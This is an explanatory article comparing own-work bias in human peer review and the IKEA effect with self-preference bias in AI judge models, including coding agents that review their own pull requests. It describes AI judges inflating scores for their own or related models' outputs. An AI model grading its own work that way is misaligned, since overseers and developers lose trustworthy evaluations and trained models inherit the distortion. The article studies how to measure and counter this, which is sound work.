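# What Research on Own-Work Bias in Peer Review Implies for AI Models Grading AI Models

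## How peer review works and how models grade models

In peer review, researchers assess the work of others in their field before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Since about 2023, AI developers have relied on a similar arrangement for the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A judge model grades what another model, the generator, wrote, though the same model can fill both roles. Both arrangements are open to own-work bias, which means judging work more favourably than it deserves because it is one's own or builds on one's own. Journals, conferences and funders have safeguards against this bias in people, and anyone who sets up a model-graded evaluation or has to decide whether to trust one may want to know which of those safeguards would also help with models.

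### A paper's path through review

An author submits a manuscript to a journal or, in much of computer science, to a conference. A journal editor or conference programme chair then looks for reviewers who know the subject. Small venues can do this by hand, but the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 4,991 submissions and 3,064 reviewers in 2020, needs software. As Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues describe in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022), reviewers first indicate which submissions they want to read. The organisers also compute how well each submission matches each reviewer, using research topics and the overlap between the submission's text and the reviewer's earlier papers. The chosen reviewers have several weeks to write independent reviews, each with an overall score, and authors get a few days to respond. Reviewers and more senior committee members then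 discuss the papers and accept about one in five.

Journal reviewers usually recommend that the editor accept the manuscript, reject it or ask for a revision, but the editor decides. The same reviewers often read the revised version, so they can see whether the author did what they asked. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett, 2025) covers 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every review and every version, and 29% of those reviews were of a second or later version.

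In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is, and in open review, both do. The blinding that matters for own-work bias is hiding the author's identity from the judge, which single-blind review does not do.

Recusal means barring a judge from work in which the judge has an interest. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, tells reviewers in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) to declare all competing interests, including intellectual ones. It says reviewers should decline if they work at the same institution as an author, or have recently been an author's mentor, mentee, close collaborator or joint grant holder. They should also decline a manuscript very similar to one they are preparing.

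### Why the best reviewers often have a stake

An editor cannot exclude every reviewer whose research a paper cites, extends or contradicts, because those are often the people who understand it best. At ICML 2020, 30% of submissions had at least one reviewer whose work they cited. At the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, the share was 58%, partly because Stelmakh and colleagues needed many cited reviewers for their study and adjusted the assignment to get them. They noted earlier evidence that a citation link is a good sign of review quality.

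Danielle Li, an economist, examined the tension between expertise and bias at the US National Institutes of Health, which relies on expert reviewers to choose among grant proposals. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* gives the example of a complicated proposal in neurotoxicology. The funder will want a neurotoxicologist to read it, but that person is also the most likely to have strong feelings for or against particular investigators and research agendas. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge improved decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them, so a funder that insists on impartial reviewers loses that knowledge and may make worse decisions.

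### Three ways to use a judge model

Judge models are attractive because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to systematically compare model and human grading of chat assistants. They found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

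In pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question and two answers, typically under neutral labels such as "Response A" and "Response B", and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in only 24%. Evaluators therefore often run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The number of comparisons grows quickly as generators are added. Ten generators make 45 pairs for every question, which requires 90 calls to the judge if each pair is run in both orders.

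In the second format, the judge scores a single answer. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Grading ten generators this way takes only ten calls per question. However, the scores may not separate two answers of nearly equal quality, and they tend to shift if the evaluator switches to another judge model. The evaluator can also give the judge a reference solution, which cut GPT-4's grading failures on a small set of maths answers from 14 out of 20 to 3 out of 20.

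A rubric breaks the task up further, into a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. Some criteria are negative, so a generator loses points by meeting them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out that rubrics avoid both the order problem of pairwise comparison and the calibration problem of numeric scores. Their study also shows that some criteria are much easier to check than others. A short program can check whether an answer contains no commas, but not whether its tone suits a worried patient.

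The comma check provides ground truth, meaning a verdict that does not depend on the judge, such as the result of a program test or a known correct answer. Evaluators mostly use judge models where they have no ground truth. Researchers who study these judges, however, give them tasks with known answers, because only then can they see exactly which verdicts are wrong.

### Where the verdicts go

Many verdicts end up in benchmarks, the public tests that developers and buyers use to compare models. One current example is AA-Briefcase, in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives models 91 office tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a memo from a large pile of source files. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, judges mark each deliverable against a rubric and compare its analysis and presentation with those of another model's submission. The company's *Intelligence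 Benchmarking Methodology* lists three judge models for the rubric and three others for the comparisons. Each set has one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google, and only one judge from a set decides each verdict. Anthropic and Google, which supply some of the judges, also have models near the top of the leaderboard.

Other verdicts are used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number for each (the reward), and is adjusted to raise that number. In one of the comparison runs in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored each answer from a small Qwen model, and the researchers converted the score directly into a reward. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 30.0% to 42.2%. When the test corrected for answer length, the rate fell from 28.2%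 to 26.9%, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from longer answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) is part of a newer line of work that builds the reward from rubric criteria. In either design, training can pass a judge's quirks on to the next model, so their effects go beyond distorting a ranking.

In the last use, a model judges its own work. Coding agents are models that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Some write a change to a codebase and then review their own pull request, the formal proposal to merge that change. This is much like a journal letting authors referee their own manuscripts. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) describe the practice in *Self-Attribution Bias* and note that developers often use such self-checks to decide whether an action goes ahead.

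Self-preference is when a judge model favours its own output. The concern also covers output from the judge's model family, meaning models from one developer or lineage that share training data or design. Pombal and colleagues give the example of the 27-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, since developers train on similar data and on each other's outputs, so a family tie between models is harder to define than a shared employer or joint grant between researchers.

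Anyone choosing a judge model faces a version of the editor's dilemma. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judge models on problems with known answers and found that the models that solved more problems also judged more accurately. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in code. An evaluator who wants an accurate judge will therefore tend to choose the strongest models, which are also the ones people most want ranked. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' real requests to AI agents, two of the three judges are also contestants and score their own runs.

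### Deserved and undeserved preference

How often a judge prefers its own answers is a poor guide to how biased it is. An unbiased judge comparing a strong model's answers with a weak model's will pick the strong model's most of the time, and it should do the same when it is the strong model. A biased judge can also rank its own answers low. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, one Qwen model inflated its own scores more than all but one of the other judges, yet it ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing ones, because its answers were too weak to rank higher even with inflated scores.

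Chen and colleagues use ground truth to separate legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. They keep only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct, and they count a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 such questions and is itself correct on 80. It votes for its own answer on 78 of those 80, and on 10 of the 20 where the rival is correct. It has favoured itself 88 times when it deserved 80. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the surplus as a difference between credit the judge did not earn and merit it failed to recognise. If *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, *u* the rate at which it votes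 for itself when its answer is worse, and *r* the rate when its answer is better, then

$$\text{net bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-r)$$

which here gives 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The two terms can cancel. Had the judge also overlooked ten of its own correct answers, the net figure would be zero, even though it still claimed half of the questions it had lost. For this reason Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on the unearned credit alone.

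A judge that gives its own answer unearned credit is not necessarily favouring itself. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to grade it, and may then vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore define the bias as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. If the judge in the example also voted for a third model's wrong answers on 9 of the 20 questions, only one of its ten votes for its own wrong answers would count as self-preference. A lenient judge requires the same kind of comparison because it overrates every model's answers.

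Without ground truth, it is harder to tell whether a judge is unfairly favoring its own answers. Khullar and colleagues observe that developers build different values into their models, so a judge may rate its own answers highly because they fit the standards it applies to every answer. In that case the judge is applying its standards evenly, even if an outsider might dispute them.

Peer review has the same ambiguity. Citing a reviewer's work may improve a paper by adding a comparison it needed, and the reviewer is unusually well placed to notice when such a comparison is missing. Stelmakh and colleagues treat that improvement as a genuine change in the paper's merit and use the term "citation bias" only for any rise in the score beyond it. They have no answer key, so they must estimate that rise statistically.

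The remedy for undeserved preference depends on its cause. Reviewers may favour papers that cite them because citations help in hiring and promotion. People also tend to overvalue things they have built themselves, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. A judge model has no career to advance, and experiments are needed to find out whether anything like the IKEA effect occurs in models. Blinding removes the reviewer's knowledge of who wrote the paper, so it can help only to the extent that the preference depends on that knowledge. A peer review safeguard will therefore carry over to judge models only if models share the cause it acts on, or if it works whatever the cause. This applies to blinding, recusal, additional reviewers, declarations and penalties.

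## Whether reviewers favour work that cites or resembles their own

Reviewers seem to give slightly better scores to papers that cite them, though the largest study found this only from the second round of review onwards. The evidence on whether they favour work that resembles their own is mixed. One study found that the reviewers closest to a paper's authors were the most lenient, while another found that those closest to a proposal's topic were the harshest.

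### When a paper cites its reviewer

Reviewers whom a paper cites may score it differently from other reviewers for reasons besides citation bias. A paper outside a conference's field will probably cite none of the reviewers and also score badly. Papers are also more likely to cite experts on their subject, who may be stricter or more lenient than other reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues describe earlier studies that ran into these problems. At the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers gave higher scores to papers that cited them, but the journal may simply have sent those reviewers better papers. At a 2010 conference on internet measurement, long papers with more references to committee members were more likely to be accepted (a correlation of 0.21). The correlation was 0.13 for references to people who had served only on the previous year's committee and had no say in the decision.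 The difference may reflect citation bias, but with only 109 papers it could easily be due to chance.

Stelmakh and colleagues had 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers from ICML 2020 and the 2021 Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). They kept only papers with at least one reviewer whom the paper cited and at least one whom it did not, and modelled each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\text{quality} + \alpha_2\,\text{expertise} + \alpha_3\,\text{preference} + \alpha_4\,\text{seniority} + \alpha^{*}\,\text{citation} + \text{noise}$$

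Nobody can observe a paper's quality directly. However, two reviewers of the same paper face the same quality, so subtracting one score from the other removes that term:

$$\text{score}_{\text{cited}} - \text{score}_{\text{uncited}} = \alpha_2\,\Delta\text{expertise} + \alpha_3\,\Delta\text{preference} + \alpha_4\,\Delta\text{seniority} + \alpha^{*} + \text{noise}$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two reviewers, and α* is the number of points a citation adds when the reviewers are otherwise alike. The researchers measured expertise mainly by the reviewers' own ratings, preference by how much each reviewer had wanted to review the paper, and seniority by the organisers' division of reviewers into two groups.

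This model assumes that the influences on a score simply add up. ICML was large enough for a second analysis without this assumption. That analysis paired a cited reviewer with an uncited reviewer of the same paper, matched on expertise, preference and seniority, but only 60 papers had a usable pair.

Reviewers may rightly mark a paper down for omitting their own work, which would lower the scores from uncited reviewers without any bias. The EC review form therefore asked whether important related work was missing, and reviewers said so in 110 of 849 reviews. Two of the researchers checked those cases and found only three in which a reviewer rightly complained that their own work was missing. They found another three among the 63 ICML reviews that they checked for the paired analysis. They dropped all six papers, but they did not check the larger set of ICML reviews, so the ICML regression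 may include some deserved deductions.

| Analysis | Papers | Reviews | Average gain from a citation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, regression | 283 | 840 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, regression | 1,031 | 2,757 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched pairs | 60 | 120 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

All three analyses found a gain. The largest estimate comes from the smallest sample, and the intervals overlap, so the bias may well be about the same size at both conferences.

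Reviewers give whole-number scores, so an average gain of 0.23 could mean that about one cited reviewer in four adds a point and the rest add nothing. Stelmakh and colleagues calculated that one extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average. With EC's 496 submissions, that would be about 55 places. The average gain across all cited reviewers is closer to 2.5%, or about a dozen places. The gain matters mostly for papers near the cut-off, and committees also consider the written reviews, their own discussions and the authors' replies.

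Both conferences were double-blind, so reviewers seem to have favoured papers based on the reference list, without needing to know who wrote them. This bias need not be deliberate. However, the study is observational, and cited reviewers may be more lenient for a reason the model does not control for, such as a shared outlook. A reviewer may also rightly reward a paper for making good use of relevant work. Stelmakh and colleagues did not correct for this, reasoning that every reviewer can see which work a paper cites. That is reasonable, but a cited reviewer is better placed than the others to judge whether the paper used their work well, so the estimates may be somewhat too high.

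Barnett found that reviewers were no more likely to approve an article in their first review if it cited their work. The study covered four journals from the publisher F1000, where reviewers sign their reviews and choose between "Approved", "Approved with reservations" and "Not approved". Barnett compared reviewers who had read the same version of the same article, so differences in quality or topic between articles cannot explain the results.

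Barnett reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. For second and later versions, the estimated probability of approval was 60% among reviewers whom the article cited and 48% among the others, which gives

$$\frac{0.60/0.40}{0.48/0.52} \approx \frac{1.50}{0.92} \approx 1.6$$

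Barnett's more exact figure is an odds ratio of 1.61, with a confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.23 after adjusting for eight tests. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The probability of approval rose by 12 percentage points, not by 61%, because the ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. The number of citations mattered less than whether there were any.

For first versions, the ratio was 0.84, with approval probabilities of 46% for cited reviewers and 51% for the others. The interval runs from 0.69 to 1.03, so there may have been no difference. In the assessment published with Barnett's paper, eLife nevertheless treats the result as evidence that cited reviewers were less likely to approve.

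It is unclear why the two studies disagree about first reviews. F1000 reviewers judge only whether an article is sound, and more than half of their reviews recommend approval. The conference reviewers scored papers competing for a limited number of places. Barnett checked whether reviewers' publication counts or countries affected the results, but did not measure how expert each reviewer was in the article's topic. If close experts are harsher, that could hide a small increase in approval from reviewers who are cited. By the second version, the article's authors know who their reviewers are and can add citations to please them.

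### When a reviewer asks for a citation

Some of the gain in later versions may come from reviewers who asked for a citation, received it and then approved the article. A citation is coercive when a reviewer or editor presses authors to add it although the paper does not need it. *The power of citation* distinguishes this from a request to cite very relevant work that it would be inaccurate to omit. *Editorial bullying*, a commentary on publication ethics, describes a clearer case of pressure, in which a journal refused to review a letter to the editor unless it cited a guideline whose first author was the journal's editor-in-chief. The letter's author withdrew it.

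Surveys suggest that such pressure is fairly common. Stelmakh and colleagues cite one in which 14.1% of about 12,000 researchers said journal editors had coerced them, and another in which 22.7% of 220 researchers at a US health institute said reviewers had asked for unnecessary references to their own papers. But authors usually do not know who their reviewers are, so some may have mistaken a request to cite someone else for self-promotion.

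Barnett's study avoids that guesswork by using signed reviews. About 6% of the reviews cited the reviewer's own articles, often to ask the authors to cite them too. These reviewers were less likely to approve the article. For first versions, the probability of approval was 37% if the review cited the reviewer's own work and 51% if it did not (odds ratio 0.57). For later versions, the probabilities were 14% and 51% (odds ratio 0.15).

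Barnett then looked at 441 reviews in which the first version had not cited the reviewer and the reviewer had brought up their own work. Reviewers approved 92% of the second versions that cited them and 76% of those that did not. This is the most direct sign of reviewers giving approval in return for citations, but Barnett had not planned the analysis and did not match reviewers of the same article. Authors who added the citation may also have addressed the reviewer's other requests more thoroughly, so their articles may have deserved approval more often.

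Reviewers may be right to withhold approval until a missing citation is added, because the omission can be a real flaw. To test this explanation, Barnett looked at reviews that cited other people's work. If reviewers withhold approval in order to get cited, they should be less strict when they have nothing to gain. They were about equally strict, with odds ratios for approval of 0.53 for first versions and 0.18 for later ones, close to the 0.57 and 0.15 for reviews that cited the reviewer's own work. Low approval among reviewers who want a citation is therefore weak evidence of coercion.

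The two groups did differ in how often they chose "Not approved", the most negative verdict. Reviewers who cited other people's work were more likely to choose it than reviewers who did not. The odds ratios for giving one of the two better verdicts were 0.62 for first versions and 0.34 for later ones. Reviewers who cited their own work showed no clear difference, with ratios of 1.11 and 0.80. Barnett suggests they may have wanted to give the authors a chance to revise the article and add the citation, which "Approved with reservations" allows.

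This second comparison is suggestive at best. It was also unplanned, and the confidence intervals for the two kinds of request overlap, especially for later versions. Reviewers who point to other people's work may be more critical in general. A better test would be whether approval rises as much when authors add a requested citation to somebody else's paper, but Barnett reports no such figure to compare with the 92% and 76%.

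The wording of the reviews is similarly mixed. In a random sample of 20 that cited the reviewer's own articles, some gave a specific scientific reason. For example, a review of an article on plaice, a flatfish, pointed to published work on large chromosomal rearrangements in the same species. Others only vaguely suggested considering additional publications. One review cited six of the reviewer's own papers without justification and contained the phrase "Certainly! Here are some potential review questions for the manuscript", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

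Authors often agree when reviewers ask them to cite the reviewers' own work. *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review* (Peebles, Scandlyn and Hesp, 2020) examined 932 review reports on 373 papers in BMC Medicine, a general medical journal that at the time told authors who their reviewers were. About a quarter of the reports asked for at least one extra citation. Reviewers requested 581 citations in total, about a third of them (195) to their own work. Authors added 65.1% of these, compared with 52.1% of the citations to other people's work. On 35 papers, reviewers asked only for citations to their own work, and authors added at least one in every case.

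Peebles and colleagues see signs of an unspoken exchange, in which authors accept the citation because the reviewer has recommended their paper. But reviewers know their own papers best, so the ones they suggest may simply be more relevant. The researchers did not judge relevance, so they cannot rule this out. The study also covers only papers that the journal published. If authors who refused were more likely to be rejected, the true rate of compliance is lower than these figures suggest.

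### When the work is close but does not cite the reviewer

A reviewer can be close to a paper's authors by having worked with them, or by studying the same thing in the same way. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, measured closeness through co-authorship, using reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. Reviewers who had ever published with one of a manuscript's authors were at distance 1, co-authors of co-authors were at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more. The reviewers could see the authors' names.

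Across all manuscripts, scores were about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), for each step closer a reviewer was to the manuscript's authors. The difference fell to about 0.11 points when the researchers compared reviewers of the same manuscript, so roughly half of the apparent favouritism may have come from closer reviewers receiving manuscripts that more distant reviewers also liked. Even with this smaller effect, the model predicted that past co-authors would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

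Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that kindness to friends is the main explanation. PLOS ONE asks reviewers only whether the science is valid, and it accepts about 70% of submissions, so a friend's paper needs little help. Scores also kept falling between distance 2 and distance 3, by about 0.09 points, although reviewers at either distance had little to gain from doing the authors a favour.

They argue instead that researchers who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought, and so agree on which methods and assumptions are sound. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about how far findings in mice apply to humans. A reviewer may approve of a paper because it takes the approach the reviewer would have taken, without meaning to help its authors. A judge model could also develop this preference, because it doesn't depend on personal ties or career interests.

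The evidence for this explanation is indirect. PLOS ONE let authors suggest reviewers at the time, and authors had suggested more than half of the past co-authors who reviewed their papers. They presumably chose people who would like the work, and the regressions did not adjust for this. The study also has no independent measure of validity, so it cannot show whether close reviewers were too kind, which would be own-work bias in a broad sense, or distant reviewers were too harsh on methods they did not share.

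*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with grant proposals that found an effect in the other direction. A US medical school was offering small grants for research on endocrine disease. The researchers running the experiment randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, about a third of whom had published on the disease, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. Because the assignment was random, differences in the proposals they received cannot explain a difference in scores between evaluators whose own research was close to a proposal and those whose research was further away.

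The researchers measured closeness by comparing the medical keywords assigned to each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. The closest evaluators gave the lowest scores, about one point lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant evaluators. That difference is large relative to the standard deviation of the scores, which was 1.7 points after the researchers removed the average differences between proposals and between evaluators.

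Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work more likely because experts notice more of a proposal's problems than because of rivalry. A nearby proposal could compete with the evaluator's own research, but rivalry would be expected to make evaluators especially hard on proposals that were very close to their work, or both close and highly original. Boudreau and colleagues found neither pattern. Scores changed steadily with distance, and the effect was similar for junior and senior evaluators. These results fit the expertise explanation better, though a mild rivalry that grew gradually with closeness would be hard to distinguish from it.

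The same evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, those with the most keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so this result is less secure than the one on closeness. But it suggests that people can be hard on work in their own area and still prefer work that follows a familiar pattern.

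The findings of the neuroscience and grant studies may be compatible. Two researchers can work on the same topic but belong to opposing schools, and a co-author's approval may depend on shared methods that topic keywords do not capture. The PLOS ONE reviewers also knew whose work they were reading, while the grant evaluators did not. Li's study of the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers also knew the applicants' names, found a bias in favour of related work. As in the neuroscience study, Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of merit, so they cannot tell whether the closest experts were too harsh or the others too generous.

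## Why people overvalue what they made themselves

Reviewers usually judge other people's work, but a judge model may grade its own. The nearest human parallel is a person valuing something they made. Most experiments on this use household goods and toys rather than research papers, because people can make such items in a few minutes and researchers can compare them with identical copies made by someone else.

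### Boxes, origami and Lego

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave 52 students a plain black IKEA storage box. Some assembled the box, while others inspected one that was already assembled. Each student then bid for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and students who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. This rule encourages honest bids because bidding too high risks overpaying and bidding too low risks missing a bargain.

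Students who built a box bid an average of $0.78 for it, while non-builders bid an average of $0.48 for an identical one. The builders could not customize their boxes, so they cannot have bid more because their boxes suited their taste better.

A second experiment, with 106 people, compared bids for origami made by amateurs and experts. Some participants folded a paper frog or crane and bid an average of $0.23 for it. Others, who did not know who had made these pieces, bid $0.05 for them. Another group bid $0.27 for pieces by experienced folders, so the amateurs valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued the experts'.

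Someone may bid high for a paper frog they made because they want a souvenir, while knowing that nobody else would want it. The bid shows own-work bias only if the maker misjudges how good the frog is. To check this, Norton and colleagues had another 14 students fold a crane, bid for it and estimate what the average student would bid. They bid $0.19 and expected others to bid $0.21, about four times what non-makers had offered in the main experiment. This suggests that they did misjudge their cranes, but the group was very small and the researchers report no outside bids for those cranes.

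The effect also seems to depend on completing the work. In a third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets. Some received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student bid on their own set and on their partner's. Those who built a model and kept it intact bid about twice as much for their own set as for their partner's. In the other two groups, the difference was small enough to be chance.

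In the last experiment, 39 students started assembling a storage box, and the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 for their box, and those who were stopped bid $0.59. This is weaker evidence, because an unfinished box may be worth less to anyone, and no group bid on a box that someone else had left unfinished.

### Effort, pride and ownership

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes three main explanations for the IKEA effect: effort, pride in completing something, and a sense of ownership.

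According to the effort explanation, people who have worked hard for something convince themselves that it was worth the effort. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Aronson and Mills had women go through an initiation before joining a discussion group. The women who had the most embarrassing initiation liked the group best, although all of them heard the same dull discussion.

Effort alone does not explain the Lego results, since the students who built their sets and took them apart did the most work but did not value their sets most. *When and how does labour lead to love?* (Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood, 2018) tested effort more directly with 128 children aged five and six. Some children attached all ten pieces of a foam monster and others only the last five. The children then divided ten coins between pairs of toys to show how much each was worth. Those who attached all ten pieces did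 not value their monster more than those who attached five. However, sticking pieces on a monster is fun, so it may not have felt like effort to the children.

The evidence that pride is a cause comes mainly from *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012). People who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, compared with $0.57 from people given it ready-made. Participants then reported how proud they were of the car and whether they planned to show it off. Adjusting for these answers cut the estimated effect of building from $0.62 to $0.29, and the remaining $0.29 could be due to chance. But participants answered after bidding, so a high bid may have led them to report more pride.

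A second experiment by Mochon and colleagues avoids this problem by varying how much people needed a boost to their self-image. Before seeing a storage box, 119 students wrote about either their most important personal value or the one they had ranked ninth out of eleven. Writing about an important value tends to make people feel more secure about themselves. Among students who wrote about the ninth value, builders bid $0.72 and non-builders $0.46. Among those who wrote about their most important value, builders bid $0.49 and non-builders $0.58. Builders who already felt secure showed no sign of the IKEA effect, as the pride explanation predicts, although the difference between the two writing groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

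The third explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours, regardless of legal right. According to *Owning what one did not make* (2026), people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it closely and investing themselves in it. Making something can involve all three. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) replicated the finding that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and its results pointed to psychological ownership as a cause.

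Norton and colleagues doubted that psychological ownership explained the effect, because the students who took their Lego apart had handled it longest and still bid less than the builders. Marsh and colleagues also questioned this explanation after telling 64 children that their monsters would stay on a museum wall. The children still raised their valuation of their own monster by 0.92 coins on average, while their valuation of an identical one hardly changed. Neither result rules out psychological ownership. A child may feel that a monster on a museum wall is still theirs, as Marsh and colleagues acknowledge, and a student who has dismantled a Lego dog may feel that what they made no longer exists.

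### How large the effect is

Pelled combined 45 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results. The studies used different products and measures, so Pelled converted each result to Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average value to makers} - \text{average value to non-makers}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

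In the first storage box experiment, the bids differed by $0.30 and the standard deviation within the groups was about $0.53, so *d* was about 0.57. Pelled's average across the 45 studies was also 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.69. If valuations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maker would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

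The true average is probably smaller. Researchers are less likely to publish small studies that find little or no effect, and Pelled's collection showed signs that such studies were missing. A method called trim and fill estimates how many studies are missing and what they would have found, assuming that results scatter evenly around the true average. It reduced *d* to 0.38, which means a random maker would value the item more than a random non-maker about 61% of the time. The correction is rough, because small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as using tasks that involve people more.

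The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of work. Products that people assembled on a computer without customising them had a *d* of only 0.29, and the confidence interval included zero. For digital products that people customised, *d* was 0.63. A research paper is closer to the customised products, since its authors choose nearly everything in it. But people who customise a product also get something that suits their taste, so they may have good reason to prefer it.

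Of the three explanations, ownership has the most support. In the 13 studies that measured psychological ownership, the more that making a product increased this feeling, the more it increased the value people placed on the product. This is a correlation across studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Pelled found no such pattern for pride and related feelings, but only four studies had measured them, too few to rule pride out.

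No journal seems to have published a meta-analysis of the IKEA effect since. *Owning leads to valuing* (Białek, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is the closest, but it covers the effect of owning something rather than making it. The average effect across its 26 samples was also about 0.57, on a scale almost identical to *d*. Ownership could therefore be strong enough to explain much of the IKEA effect, but the two meta-analyses cover different experiments, so the matching figures do not show that it does.

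### Making something or believing you made it

People normally know what they have made, so it is hard to separate the effect of making something from the effect of believing you made it. *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain* (Koster, Sharot and colleagues, 2015) separated the two by giving people so many similar objects that they could not always remember which ones they had made.

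Participants first saw pictures of 80 Converse shoes, all the same model but in different colours and patterns, and suggested a price for each. They then put together 40 of the shoes on the company's website, following exact instructions for every part, and watched videos of someone putting together the other 40. Finally, they priced all 80 again and said whether they had made each shoe or watched someone make it, or that they did not know. The researchers asked what an average customer should pay, so a participant's attachment to a shoe was not a good reason to raise its price.

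When the 19 people in the analysis said whether they had made a shoe or watched it being made, they were wrong 47.5% of the time, which is little better than guessing. They raised their prices more for shoes they believed they had made than for shoes they believed they had watched being made, whether or not they were right. Actually having made a shoe had no detectable effect on how much they raised its price.

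Participants had not initially given higher prices to the shoes they later claimed to have made, so the first prices do not support the objection that they simply claimed the shoes they liked. However, they may have come to like some shoes more during the experiment and then assumed they had made those.

A second experiment, with 26 new participants, tested this possibility. The researchers hid the shoes while participants made them or watched someone make them. Just before participants priced each shoe again, a message told them whether they had made it or watched someone make it, and half of these messages were false. Participants raised their prices more for shoes they were told they had made (p = 0.05). As in the first experiment, actually having made the shoes had no detectable effect. Excluding the ten participants who suspected that some of the messages were random strengthened the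 evidence for an effect of belief (p = 0.01).

Both experiments were small, and the first result of the second experiment was borderline. They also do not show that effort is irrelevant, since clicking through a list of colours takes little effort, and Koster and colleagues accept that working harder might raise the value further. But the second experiment is good evidence that people can value something more because they believe they made it, even when they did not. Researchers can test models in a similar way, by labelling a text as the model's own work or somebody else's.

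### How authors see their own papers

Research papers differ from shoes and storage boxes because they take months to write and can affect a career. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference with about 9,000 submissions. Shortly after the deadline, they asked authors to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

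Only 27% of the respondents' estimates were for papers that the conference later accepted, so the respondents did not simply have better papers. Estimates of up to 35% were fairly accurate. Above 35%, the acceptance rate did not rise with the estimate.

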